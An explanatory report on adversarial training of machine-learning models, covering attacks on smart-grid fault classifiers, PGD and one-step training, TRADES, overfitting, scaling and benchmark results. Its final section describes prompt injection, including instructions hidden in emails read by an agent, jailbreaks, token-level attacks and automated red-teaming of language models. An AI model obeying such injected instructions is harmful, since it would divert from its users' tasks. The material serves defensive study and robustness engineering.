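# Standards for adversarial training of machine-learning systems, and what critical infrastructure would need from them

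## What adversarial training is, and what a standard for it would do

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, the developer repeatedly alters inputs to make the model fail, and trains it to give the right answer on those inputs too. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers in the 2010s, and engineers have since applied it to many other kinds of model, including some that monitor power grids. A technical standard for adversarial training would set out what the training must include or achieve, in terms an outsider could check.

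When a tree brings down a power line, voltages across the electricity network change, and a classifier can use the pattern to estimate where the fault is and so where the repair crew should go. In *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2023) built such a classifier for a simulation of the IEEE 13-node test feeder, a small reference model of a distribution network. They divided the feeder into four zones, injected 11 types of short circuit at 22 fault resistances, and recorded the voltages at four points, which gave 3,872 samples. A small neural network then learned to identify the zone from 48 features computed from the voltages, and was right 71.3% of the time.

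They then assumed an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can shift its input features slightly, by up to 0.04. Under the strongest attack they tried, accuracy fell to 16.0%, worse than picking one of the four zones at random. Random noise did far less damage, so the harm comes mostly from the direction of the change. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer, such as sending the crew to zone 3 when the fault is in zone 2. This is harder, and accuracy was 26.5% when the same method had to produce a chosen wrong zone.

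Other grid models feed more directly into control. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, describes classifiers that identify events such as the switching of a load or a capacitor bank. Their output guides remedial actions and preventive maintenance, so a wrong label can prompt a wrong action. *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models* (2024) found that attacks significantly reduced the accuracy of such a classifier on a simulated 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid.

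The fall to 16% may not carry over to a real feeder. Ardito and colleagues limited only the size of the change, so the altered features need not match any voltages the network could physically produce. The 2023 review reports that two standard attacks from image research introduce errors into sensor measurements that are large enough to detect easily. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) goes further, concluding that image-style attacks do not work well against detectors of forged grid measurements because the attacker has to obey physical law and stay hidden at the same time. The 16% probably shows how an undefended model performs when the attacker has a lot of freedom.

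### The terms and the training objective

Ardito and colleagues ran an evasion attack, which alters the inputs to a model in use. Each altered input is an adversarial example, meaning an input changed, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong or unwanted output.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources it has. In the fault case, the attacker wants the model to predict the wrong zone, knows the model completely and can change the input features slightly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an attack with full knowledge "white-box", one with little or no knowledge "black-box", and those in between "gray-box". White-box assumptions are very strong, and testers use them mainly to see the worst case. Hiding a model's internals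 protects it less than one might expect, because recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, under a stated measure of size. One common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each number in the input to at most ε. Another is the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole change. The value of ε means little without the measure and the units. For example, Ardito and colleagues do not convert an ε of 0.04 into volts, so a grid engineer cannot tell from the paper whether it lies within normal meter error.

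Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Under a worst-case attack, it can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. It also varies widely with the threat model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy was 46% against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against weaker black-box attacks, including some built on a different model and then used on this one.

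The same paper gives the objective that most later work on adversarial training starts from:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}}\ \Big[\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is an input, y is its correct label, f is the model, and θ is the model's parameters. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all δ no larger than ε. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The formula reads from the inside out. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed change that causes the largest loss. The expected value E averages those worst losses over the data. The developer then chooses the parameters that make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which S allows no change to the input.

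If the developer drove this quantity to near zero, almost no attack inside S would work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the inner maximum is generally too hard to compute exactly for a large neural network. In practice, developers run an attack inside the training loop to search for a change that produces a high loss, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the model's gradient in several small steps. The loss this inner attack finds is a lower bound on the worst case, so a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is.

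The other difficulty is choosing S, the set of allowed changes to an input. Mądry and colleagues insist that the developer has to specify this set first, and for images they choose it to capture what looks the same to a person. That criterion doesn't work for a vector of voltage features, which people don't judge by eye. For a grid model, S should probably contain only changes that keep the readings consistent with the physics of the network, and a plain ε-ball includes many that do not.

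### What the term does not cover

People often use "adversarial training" loosely for several neighbouring activities, and a requirement that does the same will be hard to enforce.

Adversarial testing means attacking a finished model and recording how it performs. Ardito and colleagues tested their fault classifier this way but never adversarially trained it. Red-teaming is a broader, structured search for flaws in a whole AI system, often with adversarial methods. Neither changes the model's parameters. A developer can add the failures a red team finds to the training data, but a supplier's report of a red-team exercise does not show that any training followed.

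Input filtering also leaves the model unchanged. It blocks or cleans suspicious inputs before they reach the model. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues describe filters that strip instructions out of third-party text to defend against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes, meant to divert it from its task). For classifiers, the NIST taxonomy cites a result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them robustly, so filtering is not an easier solution.

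Defences against data poisoning deal with an attacker who tampers with the training data. They usually remove suspicious samples or change the learning algorithm so that a few bad samples matter less. The second approach is, confusingly, called "robust training". The distinction between poisoning and evasion matters in industrial plants because operators often retrain attack detectors on fresh plant data as the monitored signals drift. An attacker who can imitate a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to ignore the real attack later, and training on evasion examples does not address this.

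"Adversarial training" has a second technical meaning: training a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to spot it. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, use this method to make forged grid measurements more realistic. So a contract clause that asked only for "adversarial training" would, as worded, cover a method for building attacks on the grid.

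Finally, resistance to an attacker differs from resistance to bad weather and broken sensors. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) found that fault classification in power-system protection stayed highly stable when sensors or whole substations dropped out. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) found more mixed results when noise was added. One classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections, fell from 0.74 to 0.27, while a neural network stayed above 0.95 under every disturbance tested. These tests are useful, but none of them involves an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of the field, excludes natural noise from adversarial robustness. The fault-zone classifier,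 for example, coped much better with random noise than with deliberate changes.

### What a standard can require

A technical standard is a document, usually agreed in a committee of a recognised body, that sets out requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. To claim conformity, a supplier must meet the standard's normative clauses, which typically use the word "shall". The informative parts provide explanation and advice. The NIST taxonomy is informative throughout. It lists adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion, but as voluntary guidance it does not require anyone to use it.

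Conformity assessment means showing that something meets specified requirements, by testing, inspection, audit, certification and similar means. *Conformity assessment* (2026), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is a guide to writing documents that can support this work. It separates the requirements for the thing being assessed, the methods for testing it, and the rules for running the assessment as a whole. For the fault classifier, a minimum robust accuracy would be a requirement, the attack and its settings would be a test method, and the rules would cover who may run the test and on what terms they issue a certificate. The guide's principles also include comparable results, which are hard to achieve if each laboratory picks its own attack.

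Some standards have legal force at one remove. A harmonised standard is a European standard that supports a particular EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a product that meets it enjoys a presumption of conformity with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A supplier may take another route, but then has to make the case for compliance without that presumption. (Which standards and laws bear on adversarial training, and how far they go, is the subject of a later section.)

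Requirements for adversarial training can take quite different forms, and the fault classifier shows what each would leave open.

A process requirement prescribes what the developer does, such as "train with a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 0.04". An auditor can check it against the training code and logs, but it does not determine the result. A developer could comply by using ten steps of 0.001 each, starting from the original input, which can move a feature by at most 0.01, a quarter of the budget.

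A performance requirement prescribes the outcome and leaves the method open, for example "under attack at ε = 0.04, the model shall name the correct zone for at least 60% of test faults". How strict this is depends entirely on the attack used in the test. At that budget, the undefended classifier of Ardito and colleagues scored 16.0% against one attack and 63.1% against another, a targeted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. If the test used the second attack, this classifier would pass without any adversarial training.

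An assurance level prescribes how much evidence must support a claim and who must provide it. At a low level, the developer's own test report might be enough. A high level might require an independent laboratory with full access to the model to design an adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of a particular defence to defeat it. The 60% threshold could be the same at both levels, but a buyer would have more reason to trust a claim of meeting it at the high level.

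None of this by itself makes a model robust. Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness as a property of a model, safety as a property of a system and governance as a property of an organisation, and they note that governance gives no direct technical assurance of the other two. A standard that required only a written policy on adversarial attacks would cover only governance.

### Training rigour

Each of these requirements assumes some idea of what counts as more or less adversarial training. Training rigour, which some writers call "sophistication", means how strong, broad and well evidenced a model's adversarial training is. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

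The strength of the inner attack matters because the model learns only from the failures that the attack finds. Vassilev and colleagues write that stronger attacks in training make the model more resilient. The range of attacks covered is a separate matter. They describe a real case in which analysts found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation. Training against a very strong gradient-based attack with a small ε might not have helped much.

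Data and compute limit both. Each additional step of the inner attack requires another pass through the model for every batch of training data, and Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks also need to be considerably larger than ordinary ones. Finally, the quality of the evidence determines whether anyone outside the developer's team can believe the result. Tekeste and colleagues recommend using strong adaptive attacks, fully disclosing the attack settings, and reporting both ordinary and robust accuracy under equal budgets.

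Two recent grid models show how uneven adversarial training can be. *Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (2025) describes PGD training at ε = 0.1, in stages of rising difficulty, with replay of earlier attacks and extra weight on the hardest 20% of samples. Its data also include four kinds of forged measurements, among them replayed and stale readings. That is fairly broad, but the data set is 5,600 simulated samples, a fifth of them used for testing. *QSTAformer* (2025) applies adversarial training to a model that judges short-term voltage stability. Strong attacks made the original model collapse completely. After the training, accuracy stayed at or above 95%, which the paper describes as industrial-grade, with a loss of no more than 5%.

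These figures don't show which model was trained more rigorously. The models do different jobs on different data, and a budget of 0.1 on one set of signals can't be compared with 0.04 on another until someone expresses both in physical terms. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a general problem, with published results routinely incomparable because reliable benchmarks are lacking. There is no agreement on how many steps or restarts make an inner attack strong, which attacks make coverage broad, or what scale to use for the data, the compute or the evidence.

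## Carrying out adversarial training on a classifier

Within the adversarial training loop, the developer has many settings to choose, and some choices produce a model that looks robust and isn't.

### The training loop

The standard version uses PGD as the inner attack. With K steps and an ℓ∞ budget, it goes like this:

1. Fix the threat model. For the code, this mostly means choosing the measure of size and ε.
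2. For each input x in a batch, pick a random starting change δ⁰, with every entry between −ε and ε.
3. Take K steps that raise the loss, returning to the budget after each one.
4. Update the weights on the altered inputs.
5. Repeat for many passes over the data (epochs), saving the model at intervals, and keep the saved version (checkpoint) that does best under attack on held-out data.

Each attack step in the third stage is:

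$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows, for each feature, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Taking only the sign means every feature moves by the full step size α. The projection Π then replaces any entry of δ above ε with ε and any entry below −ε with −ε. For an ℓ2 budget, it instead shrinks all of δ to length ε if it is longer than that. Implementations usually also keep x + δ within the range of real inputs, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel.

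The weight update is the usual one, with learning rate η, except that the model sees the attacked input:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{K}),y\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues justify training on attacked inputs with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. The worst-case input changes whenever the weights do, but under the theorem, the gradient at the current worst-case input is still a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst-case input only approximately, but the loss on attacked training inputs fell steadily in the researchers' experiments.

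The settings that "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used for the CIFAR-10 photographs became the historical reference. They were ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, seven attack steps of size 2, and a standard image network made ten times wider. With ordinary training, this network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Running the same attack for longer therefore exposed errors that the seven-step version had missed.

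Seven steps of 2 levels each can move a pixel by 14 levels, nearly the full distance from −8 to 8, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget from almost any random start. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per input in each epoch because the input gets a new random start in the next epoch.

### One update by hand

For example, a classifier with two features and weights (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.3) belongs to the positive class and scores 0.7. The logistic loss for a positive example with score s is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.403 for this input.

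The attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.2. They raise the loss by lowering the score, which means decreasing the first feature and increasing the second. The worst allowed input is (0.3, 0.5). Its score is 0.1 and its loss is 0.644, so the model still classifies it correctly, but only just. For any linear classifier, the most the attacker can lower the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6.

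PGD reaches the same point. Suppose it starts at (0.6, 0.2) with a step size of 0.1. It moves to (0.5, 0.3), then (0.4, 0.4), then (0.3, 0.5). A fourth step would go to (0.2, 0.6), which is outside the budget, so projection returns it to (0.3, 0.5).

Now the developer trains on the attacked input with a learning rate of 1. The update multiplies that input by 1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.475, and adds the result to the weights, which become roughly (2.14, −0.76). The original input now scores 0.84. The attacker can lower this by 0.2 × 2.90 = 0.58, so the worst-case score is about 0.26, up from 0.1.

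An ordinary training step on the original input would have given weights near (2.17, −0.90) and a worst-case score of only 0.20. Both steps raise the original input's score, but the ordinary step increases the sum of the absolute weights from 3 to 3.07, which lets the attacker change the score slightly more. The adversarial step reduces that sum to 2.90.

In this example, a single step of 0.2 from the original input would have reached the worst case, because the gradient of a linear model points the same way everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so PGD takes several small steps.

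### One step or several

Each step takes compute, so developers would like to take only one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single-step attack that moves every feature by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

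Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that training with a single attack step can work if the step starts from a random point within the budget. With a step of 1.25ε, their CIFAR-10 model trained in 12 minutes and reached 46.1% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 (8 of the 255 pixel levels) against a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. They describe the method as being as effective as PGD training, which is fair if the comparison is with Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%. But when they gave seven-step PGD training the same faster learning schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, it reached 50.7% in 69 minutes.

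One-step training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues raised the step to 2ε, the model still classified 86.1% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. Starting from the original input instead of a random point had the same effect. They call this failure catastrophic overfitting: accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training data, while accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy) stays high. A developer can catch it by periodically running PGD on a small batch of training data and stopping when accuracy collapses. Stopping the 2ε run this way gave 40.4% accuracy under PGD, although clean accuracy was only 70.9%.

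The random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step training with a random start reached 22.2% robust accuracy at ε = 16/255, compared with 30.7% for ten-step training.

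Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that, without it, the model trains only on features that have moved by the full ε or not at all. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* instead argues that a random start helps by making the total change smaller on average, because a one-step guess is more accurate over a short distance. This explanation fits better with the failures at large steps and large budgets. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the random start isn't necessary. Without it, one-step training collapsed repeatedly but recovered each time after a few batches of PGD training.

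Multi-step training is the safer choice for developers with the resources to do it. A record that lists only "adversarial training with FGSM" is weak evidence of robustness, because that description fits both the 46.1% model and the 0.00% one.

### Which changes to train against

A trained model's robustness depends on the budget and the measure of size used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of ε = 0.3 on a 0–1 pixel scale. Its accuracy under attack stayed high at budgets up to 0.3 and dropped sharply just above that.

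A larger ε covers more attacks but makes the task harder. Wong and colleagues trained and tested two models on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At 2/255, the model had 60.9% clean accuracy and 43.4% robust accuracy. At 4/255, the figures were 55.5% and 30.2%. The budget also stops making sense past a certain point. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify.

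A large enough change to the fault classifier's voltage features could also turn the signature of a fault in zone 2 into a genuine signature of one in zone 3. Training the classifier to keep the label "zone 2" would then teach it to misclassify some zone 3 faults.

Real attackers aren't limited to the measure of size that the developer chose. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which combines a review of robustness testing with a testing tool, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models faced several kinds of change. It also describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, with 16 models, nine attacks and 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. The strongest settings probably explain some of this, since they may have been far beyond anything the models trained on. Still, a test that uses only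 the training attack can't reveal this kind of weakness, so the developer has to test with attacks left out of training.

Developers can respond by training on several attack types. For each input, they can run every attack and train on whichever example has the highest loss, or on all of them. Each added attack requires more computation, and the model can remain vulnerable to attacks left out of training. Talluri recounts that Dai and colleagues followed their benchmark in 2025 with continual robust training, in which the model learns to resist new attacks over time. An added penalty on changes in the model's outputs helps it stay resistant to earlier attacks. Dai and colleagues tried more than 100 combinations of attacks, but the method offers no guarantee against types of attack outside its training.

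### Trading clean accuracy for robustness

Standard adversarial training gives the developer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a loss that provides this control, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by splitting a model's error under attack into the share of inputs that it gets wrong even without an attack, and the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that an allowed change would push them over.

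TRADES has a term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second measures how much the model's output changes when the input is altered, regardless of the true label, so training to reduce it makes the outputs more consistent. Developers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the weight as β instead of 1/λ. The inner attack has to start slightly away from the original input, because at that input the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

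The weight 1/λ sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a fairly small network on CIFAR-10, with these results among others:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

They also give an artificial example in which the conflict is unavoidable. Inputs lie along a line, and the true class alternates in strips of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs but is always wrong under attack, because an attacker can push any input into the next strip. A useless classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time in both cases, so it does better under attack. Real data need not look like this. Researchers still dispute how much of the trade-off in a real task is inherent and how much is due to imperfect training.

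With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy. The model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% and 47.0% under the same attack. Much of the gain in robust accuracy turned out to come from when training stopped, rather than from a better method.

### When to stop

Training for longer rarely does harm in ordinary deep learning, but it can make an adversarially trained model less robust, as Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test images during training. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end. When they continued training some published ImageNet models, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

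Rice and colleagues describe a problem they call robust overfitting, which develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting and also happens with multi-step attacks. The loss under attack keeps falling on the training data while the error under attack rises on data the model hasn't seen, so the training curve alone doesn't reveal the problem.

Rice and colleagues reduced overfitting by setting aside 1,000 of the training images, measuring robust accuracy on them during training, and keeping the best checkpoint. This checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set, which would not be a fair test, gave 53.3%. Several standard ways of reducing overfitting, such as penalising large weights or blanking out patches of the images, did no better on their own.

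Stopping early also removed the apparent advantage of TRADES. Plain PGD training with a well-chosen checkpoint reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the published TRADES result under a comparable attack. TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end. So two developers with identical data, attacks and budgets can report results several points apart because one kept an earlier checkpoint. TRADES is still useful for setting the balance, but it needs careful checking. Talluri cites later work showing that, with some weights, batch sizes and learning rates, TRADES produces models whose gradients mislead an attack, so the models seem more robust than they are.

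Holding data back is harder with industrial data sets. A set of 1,000 images is only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The microgrid fault data described earlier had 5,600 samples, a fifth of them for testing, so holding out 1,000 more would remove over a fifth of the training data.

### More data and larger models

Extra data helps adversarial training substantially. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, the only method that clearly beat early stopping alone was combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. This raised robust accuracy to 59.8%. More recent work uses extra images from generative models.

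Network size also affects the result. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up always predicting the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. This failure would be easy to run into on a small embedded device. In tests by Rice and colleagues, increasing network size continued to improve robustness, even though the larger networks also overfitted.

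Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far more data and larger models could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and varied the quality of the images. Then they fitted the loss on test images to a formula:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

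Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large they get. In the fitted formula, both B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so better images also lower E.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million parameters beat that 267-million-parameter model by about one point. The best model trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.7% robust accuracy with 93.7% clean accuracy, a record at the time. The recipe was fairly conventional and used ten PGD steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, TRADES with a weight of 5, and a running average of the model's weights. The training data had seven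 synthetic images for every real one, but a model trained only on synthetic images did nearly as well, at 71.7%.

However, the formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, whatever the scale. Even reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, estimated at about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

To explain the ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 attacked test images their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. By the team's criteria, 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some clearly showed a different one. If people could recognise all the images the model got right, average human accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack had made these images to fool this one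 network. But the result suggests that the standard CIFAR-10 budget is slightly too large, because it sometimes lets the attacker change the correct answer.

A grid developer can use a simulator much as these researchers used image generators. The benefit depends on how closely the simulated measurements match those from the real network, and adding more samples from a poor simulator will probably stop helping quite early.

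### The cost in compute

K-step training takes about K + 1 times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary training, one for each attack step and one for the weight update. Timings by Wong and colleagues fit this well. "Free" adversarial training, which uses a single backward pass for both the attack step and the weight update, took 13 seconds per epoch, about what ordinary training should take on the same machine. One-step training took 25 seconds, about twice as long, and seven-step training took 105 seconds, about eight times as long.

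The actual multiple can be a little lower. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten-step training takes nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, probably because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

These multiples affect training time less than the rest of the set-up does. Wong and colleagues estimated that the original code of Mądry and colleagues would need 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours, on Wong's hardware. Seven-step training with a smaller network, a faster learning schedule and lower-precision arithmetic reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes. Switching to one step, which is a weaker attack, cut that to six minutes, so nearly all of the saving came from the other changes. A supplier who says that multi-step training takes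 too much computation should therefore first explain what else they tried, at least for a small classifier. The extra computation is also needed only during training. Once in use, the model runs as fast as any other model of the same size, though it may have to be larger.

### The cost in clean accuracy, and the best current results

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not how well an ordinary model does on the same task. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled in that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as its standard tool. (A later section deals with how far to trust such tests.)

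On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models had on average 7.6 points less clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. For about half the models, Bunzel used a similar design because nobody had published results for an ordinary model of the same design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points and the other two hardly changed.

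The leading models in Bunzel's data, from July 2026, were these:

| Image set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues that is applied after training and suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, it beats the record set by Bartoldson and colleagues by about 1.6 points, using a network of the same design. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first, but that ranking is probably out of date, since MeanSparse scores higher.

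MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, lost the least clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model. It may suit an operator who can't accept many more everyday errors in return for resistance to rare attacks.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 46% in 2017 to 75%. At that perturbation budget, the best model still misclassifies a quarter of the images when an attacker has full access to it, including those it gets wrong without an attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but progress may have continued since then. Researchers may not submit their models, and some of the work from 2025 and 2026, such as the continual training of Dai and colleagues, has aims that a leaderboard with one fixed budget per track doesn't measure.

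None of these percentages applies to a classifier of grid faults or network traffic. The developer has to measure that classifier's loss of accuracy by training the same network on the same data with and without the attack and comparing the two versions on unaltered inputs.

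## Adversarial training for language models and agents

A utility might also use a language model to read contractors' emails and draft work orders. An attacker could hide an instruction in one of those emails. Developers train language models to ignore such instructions in roughly the way they train classifiers to resist altered inputs, but text lacks several properties that make the method work for images.

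### What changes when the input is text

Text has no natural perturbation budget. Changing every pixel in an image by up to 8 levels out of 255 usually leaves a picture of the same thing. In text, deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. Often there is also no original input to stay close to. In a jailbreak, for example, a user seeking help that the model should refuse can write anything.

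The search is also harder because language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, as PGD does with pixels, and has to try substitutions instead. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that one well-known attack takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to optimise 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, whereas the image attacks in the previous section take seven or ten steps. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that write and revise the text directly.

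Then someone has to judge whether an attack worked. A classifier's wrong label is easy to count, but attackers of language models have many different goals, from stealing a file to making the model answer in another language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no single grader covers them all. Automated graders also make mistakes that an attacker can exploit. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on its automated attacker, describes a test in which the model's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the reply as a violation. Training on many false successes like this could teach a model to avoid Chinese.

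An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, email or a command line, to carry out a task, so it reads text written by people other than its user. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the instructions of the developer who set up the system. In an indirect one, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, which requires no access to the agent. Developers respond by ranking the sources of text, with the system's own instructions at the top and tool outputs at the bottom, and training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. The agent should ignore an injection and finish the task, since refusing to open any email would protect it from injected emails but make it useless for scheduling maintenance.

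### Fine-tuning on collected attacks

The simplest method starts with a collection of attacks. They can come from human red-teamers, from real incidents, or from another language model that the developer has prompted to write them. The developer pairs each attack with a good response and fine-tunes the model, meaning that they continue its training on this smaller, specialised data set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{(x,a,y)\in D}{\mathbb{E}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,a)\big]$$

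Here x is the task, a is the attack text, y is the good response, and D is the collection. Training raises the probability that the model gives y. The attacks are a fixed list, so this objective doesn't have the inner maximum used for classifiers.

Many developers now use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes responses to the attacks, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This removes the need for prewritten example responses but requires a reliable grader.

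Either way, finding good attacks probably takes the most resources. With no attack running inside the training loop, an update takes about as much compute as in ordinary fine-tuning. But the collections of attacks are small, and Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in them.

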